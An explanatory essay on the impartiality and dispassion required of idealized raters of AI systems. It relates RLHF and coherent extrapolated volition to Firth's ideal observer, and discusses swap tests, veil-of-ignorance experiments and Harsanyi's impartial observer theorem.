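# Impartiality and dispassion in idealized raters of AI systems

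## The idealized rater and the ideal observer

An idealized rater is an imagined judge whose verdicts are taken as the standard for an AI system's decisions. The judge is an ordinary person with specified improvements, such as complete knowledge or unlimited time to think. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or would want. It resembles an older idea in moral philosophy, the ideal observer, an imagined judge whose reactions settle what is right on one theory of ethics. Philosophers have usually required more of the ideal observer than knowledge and time to think. In the best-known version, the observer knows everything relevant, has no personal stake in the case, and feels no emotions about it. Most proposals for idealized raters include nothing like the last two requirements.

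Developers of language models use human judgments in training, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x). Developers commonly assume that a rater prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))), so that equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. They then train the system to produce answers that score higher. AI models also do some of the rating, so a rater may be a person or a machine.

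This procedure teaches the system what raters prefer, which is a fair substitute for what is good as long as raters can tell which answer is better. Anyone can tell whether a poem rhymes, but a rater reviewing ten thousand lines of code, or a plan for sharing out a drug across a hospital network, may be able to tell only that the answer looks competent. Raters can't penalize a flaw that none of them can find, and they can reject a better plan because it looks strange. Adding raters does not help much if they all lack the same knowledge. Giving them AI assistants that look for errors does help, though it seems to raise the limit on what raters can judge more than remove it.

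### What existing proposals improve

Another response is to ask what the rater would say after learning and considering everything that matters, rather than what the rater says now. This family of ideas is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI system's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Since the idealized rater can't be consulted, the system has to predict the rater's verdict instead of judging the decision directly.

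In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. The AI's aim is whatever a person would settle on after a very long deliberation, and the AI has to work out what that would be. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without any caveats and not obviously bring about terrible consequences. His proposal mostly improves the person's circumstances. The deliberator gets time and some protection from anyone who wants to manipulate the result, but starts with their existing attachments and dislikes. Long reflection might weaken or harden these, and the definition allows for either outcome.

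The most discussed proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), goes somewhat further. It suggests that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. "Volition" is Yudkowsky's word for what people would want, as opposed to what they ask for. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Thinking faster has a similar effect. Someone who planned to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see and prefer a simpler method after an extra week of thought. The proposal includes growing up together because people form their values in company, which a model of someone reasoning alone in a padded cell would leave out.

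All of this is mainly epistemic idealization, which improves what the rater knows, can imagine or can infer. The clause about being the people we wished we were is different, and Yudkowsky explains it with a darker story about Fred. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Inspection of Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan and repudiates it. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This result depends on changing what Fred feels, not on any new fact about Steve, so the extrapolation is a non-epistemic idealization, one that alters what the rater wants, feels or stands to gain.

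Fred's own wish to be free of hatred permits that change, and Yudkowsky adds that the wish would deepen over the years. If Fred were proud of his hatred and stayed proud of it on reflection, the clause would give no ground for removing it. Yudkowsky still treats the case as less straightforward than the diamond, because it is a "medium-distance" extrapolation that the present Fred would accept only after extended education and argument.

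Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, leans further toward the epistemic side. Its three directions of improvement are knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, together with some increase in self-control. In one example, a person wants the law to forbid green shoes and sincerely believes that this wish comes from goodness of heart. The person then sees a printout of their own emotions at work, finds a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and changes their mind. Learning about the bitterness ends its influence on what they want. Self-control is harder to classify, and the Arbital account concedes that it raises the question of which parts of a self ought to control the others.

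### A rater who knows everything and has a mother

Suppose that an AI system has to divide a scarce treatment among three equally large groups of patients. It can choose between two plans.

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 further years of life each | 10 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The rater knows every fact about the case, including the diagnoses, how well the treatment works, and what the patients hope to do with the time. The rater's mother is in the third group. She will live one more year under plan A and six under plan B, and the rater prefers plan B.

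More information cannot correct this preference, because the rater isn't missing any and hasn't overlooked an argument. Yet if the mother were in the first group, the same rater might well prefer plan A, although each plan would still do exactly as much for each group. That looks like a defect in the verdict, but it doesn't mean that plan B is the wrong choice. A stranger with no relative among the patients might also prefer plan B, because nobody should be left with one year while others get ten. So full information leaves at least two questions open: whether larger gains for some patients can make up for a much smaller gain for others, and whether it should matter at all that one of the patients is the rater's mother.

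The existing proposals give no clear answer to the second of these questions. Christiano's deliberator may love the mother as much after deliberating as before. The rater would see a strong attachment to one patient in the printout of emotions, but people seldom disown love for a parent the way they disown bitterness about shoes. The clause about being the people we wished we were would also change little, since few people wish to be without such love.

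Coherent extrapolated volition also limits favoritism by having the AI act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Hardly anyone else has a special interest in this particular woman, so a single rater's favoritism should have little effect, even though Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one in 60%. Combining wishes would not remove a bias that nearly everyone shares, though. If almost all people gave extra weight to those alive now over those born later, their combined wishes would too. Pooling many people's wishes also does not help a developer who relies on the verdict of one idealized rater.

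Moral philosophers distinguished the two faults, ignorance and having a stake, long before anyone trained an AI system. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, reconstructs Adam Smith's argument from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). People learn to see their own conduct through the eyes of those around them, then notice that these actual spectators are unreliable because they either don't know the relevant facts or have a personal stake. So people imagine a spectator who has neither fault, and try to judge themselves as that spectator would.

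### Firth's six traits

Smith's spectator is an ancestor of ideal observer theory. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, explains such theories by an analogy with color. On these theories, whether something is right depends on how impartial spectators would react to it, much as, on a familiar view, whether something is red depends on how it looks to people with normal vision in good light.

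The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known modern form in a 1952 article, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". He offered it as an analysis of what moral statements mean, in which calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The "absolutism" of the title is the opposite of relativism. Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that a relativist analysis contains terms whose meaning varies with the speaker, and that Firth wanted an analysis without such terms. On Firth's analysis, two people who disagree about plan A disagree about the same thing, which is how an observer who is neither of them would react to it.

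The account then depends on the observer's traits. Firth chose them by looking at how people already decide moral questions and why they dismiss some judgments, including their own, as badly made, rather than by asking which traits would produce attractive verdicts. None of those criticisms would succeed against the ideal observer. The table lists Firth's six traits, each with an example of the everyday complaints it answers.

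| Trait | What the observer is like | A complaint it answers | Kind of idealization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-moral facts | Knows every fact that bears on the case, apart from moral facts | "You didn't know that she was already ill." | Epistemic |
| Omnipercipient | Imagines every relevant fact and consequence vividly and all at once | "You have no idea what that year would be like." | Epistemic |
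| Disinterested | Has no personal stake that affects the verdict | "You would say that. It's your mother." | Non-epistemic |
| Dispassionate | Judges without emotion | "You're just angry with him." | Non-epistemic |
| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to the same case every time | "Last week you said the opposite." | Epistemic |
| Otherwise normal | Is an ordinary human being in all other respects | None | Neither |

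Omniscience covers only non-moral facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right would be useless for defining "right". Critics make a related charge of circularity against other traits. Omnipercipience is a separate trait because a person can know a fact without taking it in. The rater may know that patients in the third group will get one year without vividly imagining what living it would be like. Consistency is the hardest trait to classify. It constrains the pattern of the observer's reactions, so a rater who always favors family satisfies it perfectly. It belongs with the epistemic traits if anywhere, since it corrects a fault in reasoning and doesn't change motives.

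The method also explains why Firth considered adding love and compassion to the list but declined, in a passage Campbell quotes. Firth saw no logical mistake in adding them, but held that a loving person, however admirable, is not necessarily a better judge. Whatever love contributes to judgment seems to come from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany it, and both are already on the list. In the treatment case, the rater would keep what they had learned at the mother's bedside about living with the disease, and set aside the wish that she in particular should live.

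Firth's own method does not obviously support this result. People criticize moral judgments for being biased or overheated, but also for being cold, and a judge with no emotions is hard to defend against that last criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) reports that some critics find it highly implausible to trust the moral judgments of someone with neither emotional responses nor particular interests, let alone to treat those judgments as defining morality.

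At least one AI proposal adopts the non-epistemic traits. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe an AI system that would help people make moral decisions and that is, like Firth's observer, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, it takes account of the user's own principles and values, so two users could get different advice about the same case. A user whose principles put family first could get advice that favors their mother, even though the system has no family ties of its own.

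### Making a decision right, or showing that it is

An ideal observer's approval can be related to rightness in two ways. On the constitutive reading, which ideal observer theorists intend, an action is right precisely because an ideal observer would favor it (Kawall 2006, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*). On the evidential reading, the action is already right or wrong, and the observer is merely very good at telling which. Ben-Moshe draws the same distinction and allows for the evidential reading, since someone who believes in independent moral facts can agree that people under suitable conditions respond to those facts correctly.

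An idealized rater can be understood in either way. The Arbital account is constitutive, because it identifies what a person means by "right" with that person's own extrapolated volition. A developer with no view about the nature of morality could instead hold that an informed and reflective rater is merely the best available guide to what is right.

On the constitutive reading, the rater's traits help determine the right answer. If the only required trait is complete information, and a rater who has it prefers plan B because of the mother, then plan B is right. It would stop being right if the hospital moved her to the first group and the rater's preference changed as a result. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to add disinterest to the list. On the evidential reading, the mother's influence on the rater is a source of error, and a trait belongs on the list only if it makes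 verdicts more accurate. That is a more modest demand, but it requires an independent way to check accuracy, and on moral questions the only check available is often another person's judgment.

Under either reading, somebody has to find out what the verdict would be. Firth wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer "will be a partial description of God", and Ben-Moshe objects that it becomes unclear how human beings could know such a figure's reactions, or why they should be bound by them. Kawall replies to the first objection that people can predict a perspective without occupying it, just as they can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation. The ideal observer is a standard for judgments, not a procedure for making them, so people may use whatever methods work, such as gathering facts, talking to others who can see their biases, and consulting people of admirable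 character. Kawall thinks this makes people reliable in a broad range of cases and accepts that they will go wrong in some complex ones. That may be good enough for everyday ethics, but it is less reassuring for AI, because the proposal to consult an idealized rater is meant for decisions that ordinary judges cannot assess.

The six traits may not be equally difficult. Kawall quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a critic of the theory, who allows that anyone may be able to adopt impartiality by effort alone but finds it much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient. A human rater cannot work out what they would say if they knew everything about three groups of patients, but they can at least try to imagine what they would say if the woman in the third group were a stranger.

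## What it means to have no personal stake, and what changes without one

A rater who imagines that the woman in the third group is a stranger is trying to be disinterested, which means having no personal stake that affects the verdict. Firth's ideal observer is disinterested in a stronger sense. He described it as "entirely lacking in particular interests", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he counted an interest as particular if describing it requires a proper name or a word such as "I", "here" or "now". The rater's wish that "my mother" should live is particular, but a wish that patients with only a year left should get more time is general, even though the mother is one of them, because anyone who holds it would want the same for another person in her position.

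Every human rater has some particular interests, but the weaker sense of disinterestedness allows for them. A rater can love their mother and still be disinterested about the treatment plans, as long as that love doesn't affect which plan they choose.

### Trading places

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined a person as impartial toward a group G in some respect if their actions in that respect are "not influenced at all by which member(s) of G benefit or are harmed". So it makes little sense to call someone impartial without saying toward whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, while preferring them to other people's children, and impartial among the job candidates in a different way, by considering only merit. Similarly,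 a rater may be impartial among a chatbot's users but favor the company that made it over all of them.

The swap test applies this idea to the rater's own place in a case. We imagine the rater trading places with someone else the decision affects, while the plans and medical facts stay the same, and check whether the verdict changes. If the rater's stake comes through a relative, the relative trades places instead. A disinterested verdict stays the same under every swap.

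Suppose the rater in the treatment case scores each plan by the average number of years it gives a patient, but counts the third group three times because the mother is in it. Plan A then scores (10 + 10 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 4.6, and plan B scores (6 + 6 + 3 × 6) / 5 = 6, so the rater chooses plan B. If the mother trades places with a patient in the first group, plan A scores (3 × 10 + 10 + 1) / 5 = 8.2 and plan B still scores 6, so the rater chooses plan A and fails the test. With equal weights, plan A scores 7 and plan B scores 6 wherever the mother is, so removing the stake reverses the original verdict.

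| Weight on the mother's group (the third) | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6 | A |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 6 | A |
| 1.6 | 6.0 | 6 | Tie |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6 | B |

If the rater gives the third group a weight of w, plan A scores (20 + w) / (2 + w), which stays above 6 until w reaches 1.6. To change the verdict, the rater would have to count the mother as more than 7 patients if each group has ten, and as more than 61 if each has a hundred. A rater whose weight is 1.5 has a stake but still chooses plan A, whichever group the mother is in. This rater passes the test on this case but would fail it on a closer one, which matters if a developer collects thousands of verdicts from the same person.

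Passing the test is also not enough to make a decision right. The encyclopedia describes a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom, after repeatedly promising it to one of them. No personal stake affects the toss, but it's still the wrong way to decide. The test also doesn't always favor plan A. A rater who thinks the worst-off group should come first will choose plan B wherever the mother is, and so will pass.

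### Caring without a stake

Being disinterested is different from being uninterested. Firth's observer has no particular interests, but it can still have general ones, such as wanting patients to live. Critics complain that the observer sounds deeply indifferent. If it is cold, the more likely reason is that it also has no emotions, which is a separate requirement.

Smith's impartial spectator better illustrates disinterest alone. Smith opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* by observing that even selfish people care about the welfare of others, though they gain nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it. When two people's interests conflict, his spectator is "a third person, who has no particular connexion with either", but can sympathize with both.

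Disinterest is also weaker than equal concern, which gives the comparable interests of everyone affected the same weight. The encyclopedia's example is an elitist who believes that powerful people have rights that ordinary people lack, and who expects anyone judging correctly to agree. A poor rater with no rich friends could hold this view and count every year of a rich patient's life twice. The rater would gain nothing from this, and would give the same verdict after trading places with a rich patient. Under Gert's definition, the rater would still be partial between rich and poor patients, because the definition excludes influence of any kind, not only influence from the judge's own position.

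### What raters of AI systems stand to gain

Raters' personal stakes are usually ordinary, and pay is the obvious one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, note that OpenAI once used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting raters. This is a reasonable way to find careful people, but it also gives applicants a reason to guess what the researchers would prefer. Reputation can similarly influence an expert who rates an answer that criticizes their own published work. Other raters are affected by what they rate, like a nurse who compares two AI-written staffing plans for her own hospital.

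Group membership is harder to notice because everyone nearby may share it. On Ben-Moshe's reading of Smith, people first imagine a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts, and only later one who can judge those standards. In a slaveholding society, the first kind of spectator might weigh the interests of "all concerned" fairly but count only slaveholders among them. The swap test reveals this only if the swaps include the people who were left out. All human raters have a stake, as humans, in decisions that set human interests against those of animals or AI systems, and AI raters may have stakes of their own.

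A personal stake can influence a rating only where the rater has discretion, and raters have a lot of it. Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion by comparing human choices in two public datasets with 21 principles for chatbot behavior, such as avoiding racism and being helpful. They had the AI model GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favored. In 15–20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so the rater had to decide which mattered more. Even when at least one principle favored an answer and none favored its rival, raters preferred the rival 28.9% of the time in the dataset from Anthropic and between 14% and 20% of the time in the one from Peking University, depending on which question they had answered.

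This is evidence that the raters used discretion, not that they acted out of self-interest. They weren't working from those 21 principles, GPT-4o may have misjudged some answers, and carelessness would produce the same pattern as bias. But a developer who looked only at the ratings couldn't tell these explanations apart.

### Imagining the stake away

The simplest remedy is to ask raters to set their interests aside. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, calls the result artificial impartiality. A person who has a reason to favor one side also has a reason to disregard that reason, and so tries to see the dispute from a viewpoint that isn't their own. Smith thought this admirable, but on Frazer's reading he also thought people typically fail to manage it fully.

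Zagzebski granted that effort alone might be enough to make someone impartial. Kawall answers her wider doubts about ideal observers by asking only that people reliably predict how such an observer would respond. Effort may not be enough even for that. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who argues that "each person's unaided thinking cannot be trusted to discern its own biases". Friedman emphasizes dialogue because other people may plainly see a prejudice that the person who holds it cannot.

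Experiments on bargaining support Friedman. In work that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed in 1997, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both sides read the same evidence, wrote down what they considered a fair settlement, and then negotiated for real money. The plaintiffs' figure was on average about $17,700 higher than the defendants'. Explaining this bias to participants beforehand did not reduce it, because they expected mainly their opponents to have it. But asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. So effort can help, but people seem to need a specific task, not just an instruction to be fair.

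One such task comes from Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned the veil into an exercise for individual decisions. They used a dilemma in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push another person off a footbridge into its path. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want to happen. Their chance of survival would be five in six if the person was pushed and one in six otherwise. Participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

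Self-driving cars make the stake easier to see. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that can either save its one passenger by driving into ten pedestrians, or save the pedestrians by swerving into a barrier and killing the passenger. The article comments on a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In one of the study's surveys, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice the passenger. Participants also liked the idea of other people buying cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but preferred to ride in one that would protect them.

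That looks like an effect of self-interest, but Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral Decision Making* that it depends on whose perspective people consider. In their account, people prefer to save the larger number when they consider both the passenger's and the pedestrians' perspectives, and the conflict appears when they see only the passenger's. If so, part of what looks like a personal stake is a failure to imagine other people's perspectives, which a more omnipercipient rater would not have.

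Huang, Greene and Bazerman designed a control for this kind of explanation. In a version with nine pedestrians, they gave one group of participants a one in ten chance of being the passenger and another group a nine in ten chance. Both groups had to work with probabilities and imagine both positions, but the second group's odds favored one side. The group with fair odds later approved more often of a car that saves the pedestrians. The researchers concluded that impartial thinking explained the effect, and that probabilistic reasoning, generic perspective taking and anchoring (the pull of an initial number) could not.

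They also tested the exercise on a real donation of $200, which could cure one person of blindness in the United States or two in India. Karen Huang explained in a Marketplace interview, *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020), that participants imagined a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. Afterward, they were more likely to choose the Indian charity. None of them expected to receive the treatment, so the exercise can weaken a preference for one's own country as well as self-interest.

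*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest figures, from a study the same group ran with others during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital has one ventilator left when a 65-year-old arrives, followed moments later by a 25-year-old. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, so the older patient would gain 15 years and the younger 55. Some participants first imagined having an even chance of being either patient, and then all participants said whether the doctor could acceptably give the ventilator to the younger one. In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of those who did the exercise said yes, against 53% of those who didn't. A replication with 1,256 people found a smaller difference, 61% against 53%, and was large enough to compare age groups.

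| Age of participant | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Without the exercise, older people were half as likely as the youngest to approve of a policy that would disadvantage people like them, but after it, approval was practically identical across age groups. The result for the oldest group rests on only 110 people, 37 of whom did the exercise. More people misunderstood the task in the exercise condition, but the change was still large when the researchers included everyone who had failed a comprehension check, with approval among the over-60s rising from 33% without the exercise to 55% with it.

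When participants said what they would selfishly want given even odds, 83% of the youngest group chose the younger patient, but only 62% of the oldest did. These figures should have been closer if the exercise had completely hidden people's ages from their own reasoning, unless older people value the years after 65 more. About four in ten people in every age group still rejected the policy after the exercise. Their age doesn't explain that, and many of them may just think that whoever arrives first should be treated first.

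### Hiding the stake from the rater

Participants in these exercises always knew their real age and nationality. A more reliable method is to keep raters from knowing which verdict would benefit them. In the lawsuit experiments, which included a version of this, 28% of pairs failed to settle when participants learned their side before reading the evidence, but only 6% failed when they learned it afterward. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, which suggests that much of the bias from having a stake arises while people are interpreting the facts.

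Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, applied the veil of ignorance to an AI system. They recruited 2,508 participants online for a tree-harvesting task in groups of four, with an AI assistant that could help some members of the group. Each member had a field, and some fields had far more trees than others. One participant chose whether the assistant would help those with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Participants earned bigger bonuses for bigger harvests. In the veil condition, participants chose before learning which field was theirs, while those in the control condition already knew.

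The table gives the veil's effect on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that the veil doubled those odds.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
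| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The two large preregistered studies are the best guide to the size of the effect, and the 9.3 from the first study is probably too high. In Study 5, participants saw charts of who would get what but no verbal description of each principle's purpose, and the veil no longer had a clear effect on their choice, which matters for anyone who wants to use the method.

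After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. This is close to a swap test on real people, and it is most revealing when repeating the original choice would cost the participant money. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and then moved to a good field, 66% of those from behind the veil repeated their choice, against 30% of those who had known their field. Many in the second group had probably chosen that principle because it benefited them in a bad field, and dropped it when it no longer did. The veil had no comparable effect among people who had chosen the largest harvest and then moved to a bad field, where only 29% of those from behind the veil repeated their choice, against 33% of the others. So people don't always keep a choice they made without knowing their position once they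 learn what it is.

A person behind a veil still has a stake but doesn't know which choice would serve it, so choosing to help the worst-off might be a kind of insurance. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for less than 3%. That comparison somewhat favors fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call it fair. Study 4 also casts doubt on the fairness explanation, because the veil moved participants toward the same principle even though they knew that no other human would gain or lose.

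The two lines of research support different plans in the treatment case. In the studies by Huang and her colleagues, the veil moved people toward saving more lives or more years, which favors plan A, while in the harvesting task it moved them toward helping the worst-off, which favors plan B. Someone with an equal chance of being in any of the three groups could defend either plan, since plan A offers seven years on average but a one in three chance of only one year, and plan B guarantees six. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which feature explains the different results, but evidently hiding people's stakes doesn't lead them to one particular principle.

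Outside the laboratory, institutions often hide stakes. Frazer mentions musicians who audition behind a curtain and journals that remove authors' names before review. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a review of deliberate ignorance in people, institutions and machines, also cites Rawls's veil as an inspiration for such practices. A developer can easily hide some stakes, for example by not telling raters which company's model wrote an answer. In the treatment case, removing patients' names would keep the rater from recognizing the mother, unless the diagnosis and age identified her. But the details that identify a person are often relevant, so hiding them conflicts with the requirement that the rater know every relevant fact. Frazer also points out that blinding works only for judges outside the dispute, because those inside it can't stop knowing who they are.

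### Choosing raters who have no stake

The remaining option is to find someone who has no personal stake. Frazer calls this natural impartiality and thinks recent philosophers have neglected it by concentrating on people who must use their imagination to set aside their own interests. On this view, Smith's impartial spectator is usually a real bystander. Most people are impartial about most disputes between strangers, without needing effort or any particular virtue.

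Frazer divides everyone into parties, whose own interests are at stake in a conflict, and spectators, whose interests are not. A spectator can be completely impartial but might fail to be, whereas a party by nature can't be. The rater in the treatment case isn't a patient and so counts as a spectator, but is plainly biased. Frazer's own example of biased spectators is two sets of parents whose children have been fighting, each sure that their own child was in the right. Spectators can also favor one side for no reason, though Frazer expects such whims to be weak and easier to overcome than a real interest.

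Rawls set out similar requirements in a 1951 article. He proposed testing ethical principles against the judgments of competent judges, meaning reasonably intelligent and informed people who try to allow for their own prejudices and can sympathize with other people's interests. He also required that the judge not stand to gain personally from the verdict and be safe from its consequences, such as punishment for deciding one way rather than the other. An employer can meet some of these conditions for raters of AI systems by paying the same for every verdict and never dismissing anyone for disagreeing with the researchers.

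In experiments published in 2000, James Konow paid third parties a fixed fee to divide money that two other people had earned through clerical work, so they had no financial stake in the division. They mostly divided it in proportion to the work each person had chosen to do. People who divided the money between themselves and a partner tended to keep more than this standard allowed, and Konow concluded that some of them had persuaded themselves that the larger share was fair.

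The difference between parties and spectators is sometimes small. Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to judge a self-driving car's choice between one passenger and one pedestrian from the position of the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Those who took the passenger's position were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's. But most of those in the passenger's position still preferred to sacrifice the passenger, according to a later paper, *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. They were only imagining being the passenger, so real passengers might be less willing to sacrifice themselves.

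The observers, who had no stake in the outcome, also disagreed with one another. Among those told to think carefully, 38% would sacrifice the pedestrian in one version of the dilemma, compared with 29% in a second version where the car would have to turn deliberately toward the pedestrian. They were responding to the deliberate turn, which many people consider morally important, and having no stake is no reason to ignore it.

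A real spectator may also help people who do have a stake. In an experiment Frazer cites, students predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately from another student's reaction to the same person than from a detailed profile. He suggests that people might likewise become more impartial by consulting an actual bystander than by trying to imagine an ideal one. When he wrote, nobody had tested this for moral judgments.

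Spectators with no personal stake are hard to find. People don't always reveal their interests, and each party to a dispute has a reason to present an ally as neutral. For a decision about one hospital, a developer could hire raters in another country and get quite close to what Frazer has in mind. For a decision about how AI systems should affect jobs everywhere, or how much risk humanity should accept, there may be no human without a stake.

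An idealized rater avoids this difficulty because the developer can specify that it has no stake. But somebody still has to predict the rater's verdict, and that person will usually have a stake. If a company predicts whether a disinterested rater would judge the company's own AI system safe enough to sell, the prediction may contain the bias that the rater was meant to lack.

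## From having no stake to counting everyone equally

Requiring that a rater have no stake removes one reason for preferring a plan but supplies no other. A rater who always picks whichever plan comes first in the alphabet has nothing to gain in the treatment case, and would choose plan A wherever the mother was. A rater who wanted people in general to die sooner, without caring which people, would choose plan B because it provides fewer years in total, and would also pass the swap test. Firth's observer may have general interests, but the definition of disinterest doesn't require those interests to be kind.

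Most people expect an impartial judge to have equal concern for everyone, as well as no stake in the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Equal concern is a separate assumption from having no stake, even if it is self-evident, so a developer who wants it has to add it or derive it from something else.

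### Anonymity

Part of equal concern can be stated exactly as a condition economists call anonymity, which requires a verdict to stay the same however people are reassigned to positions. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) calls it the Principle of Impartiality and applies it to outcomes. Two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. In symbols, if xᵢ is person i's well-being, then (x₁, …, xₙ) is exactly as good as any reordering of it.

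The swap test is weaker than anonymity because it moves only the rater or someone the rater is attached to, while anonymity also covers exchanges between strangers. Suppose the first group is rich and the rater is the poor elitist, who counts every year of a rich patient's life twice. Plan A scores (2 × 10 + 10 + 1) / 4 = 7.75 and plan B scores 6, so the elitist chooses plan A. If the rich patients trade places with the third group, plan A scores (10 + 10 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 5.5 and the elitist chooses plan B. The elitist has no stake in either verdict, but the verdict changes when the two groups trade places, which violates anonymity.

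The effect of anonymity depends on what the description of a position includes. If it includes only levels of well-being, anonymity also makes the father's promise of the heirloom to one of his two sons irrelevant, since both sons would enjoy it equally. We could add the promise to the description, but the elitist could then ask to add wealth. Deciding which facts belong in the description is already a moral decision.

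Anonymity doesn't guarantee concern either. The alphabetical rater satisfies it, and so does the one who wants people to die sooner. Equal concern requires at least one more condition, which economists call the Pareto principle: an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Together the two conditions can settle some cases that look hard. Suppose plan C gives the first group 2 years and the other two groups 10 each. Every patient in the first group gets eight fewer years under plan C than under plan A. But anonymity makes plan C exactly as good as an outcome of 10, 10 and 2, which is better than plan A for the third group and worse for nobody. So plan C is better than plan A. The conditions don't rank plans A and B, though. Listed from the worst-off group to the best-off, plan A gives 1, 10 and 10 and plan B gives 6, 6 and 6, so plan B is higher in the first position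 and plan A is higher in the other two.

Equal treatment is different from equal concern, so the fact that plan B gives everyone the same doesn't show that equal concern favors it. A court that sentenced every defendant to a year in jail, guilty or innocent, would treat them all alike without treating them as equals. Rawls (1971) makes a related point in *A Theory of Justice*, that people with rival conceptions of justice can agree that institutions should make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and still disagree about which principles follow.

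### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi thought that impartiality and rational choice under risk together led to one rule. In a 1953 paper he proposed that a moral judgment is the preference a person would have if they didn't know who they would be and had an equal chance of being anyone. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar idea in a single paragraph in 1945.

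Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, takes the mature version of Harsanyi's argument apart into its assumptions. The observer first has to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another, such as being a third-group patient under plan A and a first-group patient under plan B. This includes taking on the person's tastes as well as their circumstances. When the observer compares two situations for the same person, the observer must follow that person's own preferences. The observer must also rank gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up. Finally, the moral value of a situation is its value to an observer who has a 1/n chance of being each of the n people in it. It follows that

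W(x) = (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n

where W(x) is the moral value of situation x and u₁(x) is its utility for the first person. The best situation is the one with the highest average utility.

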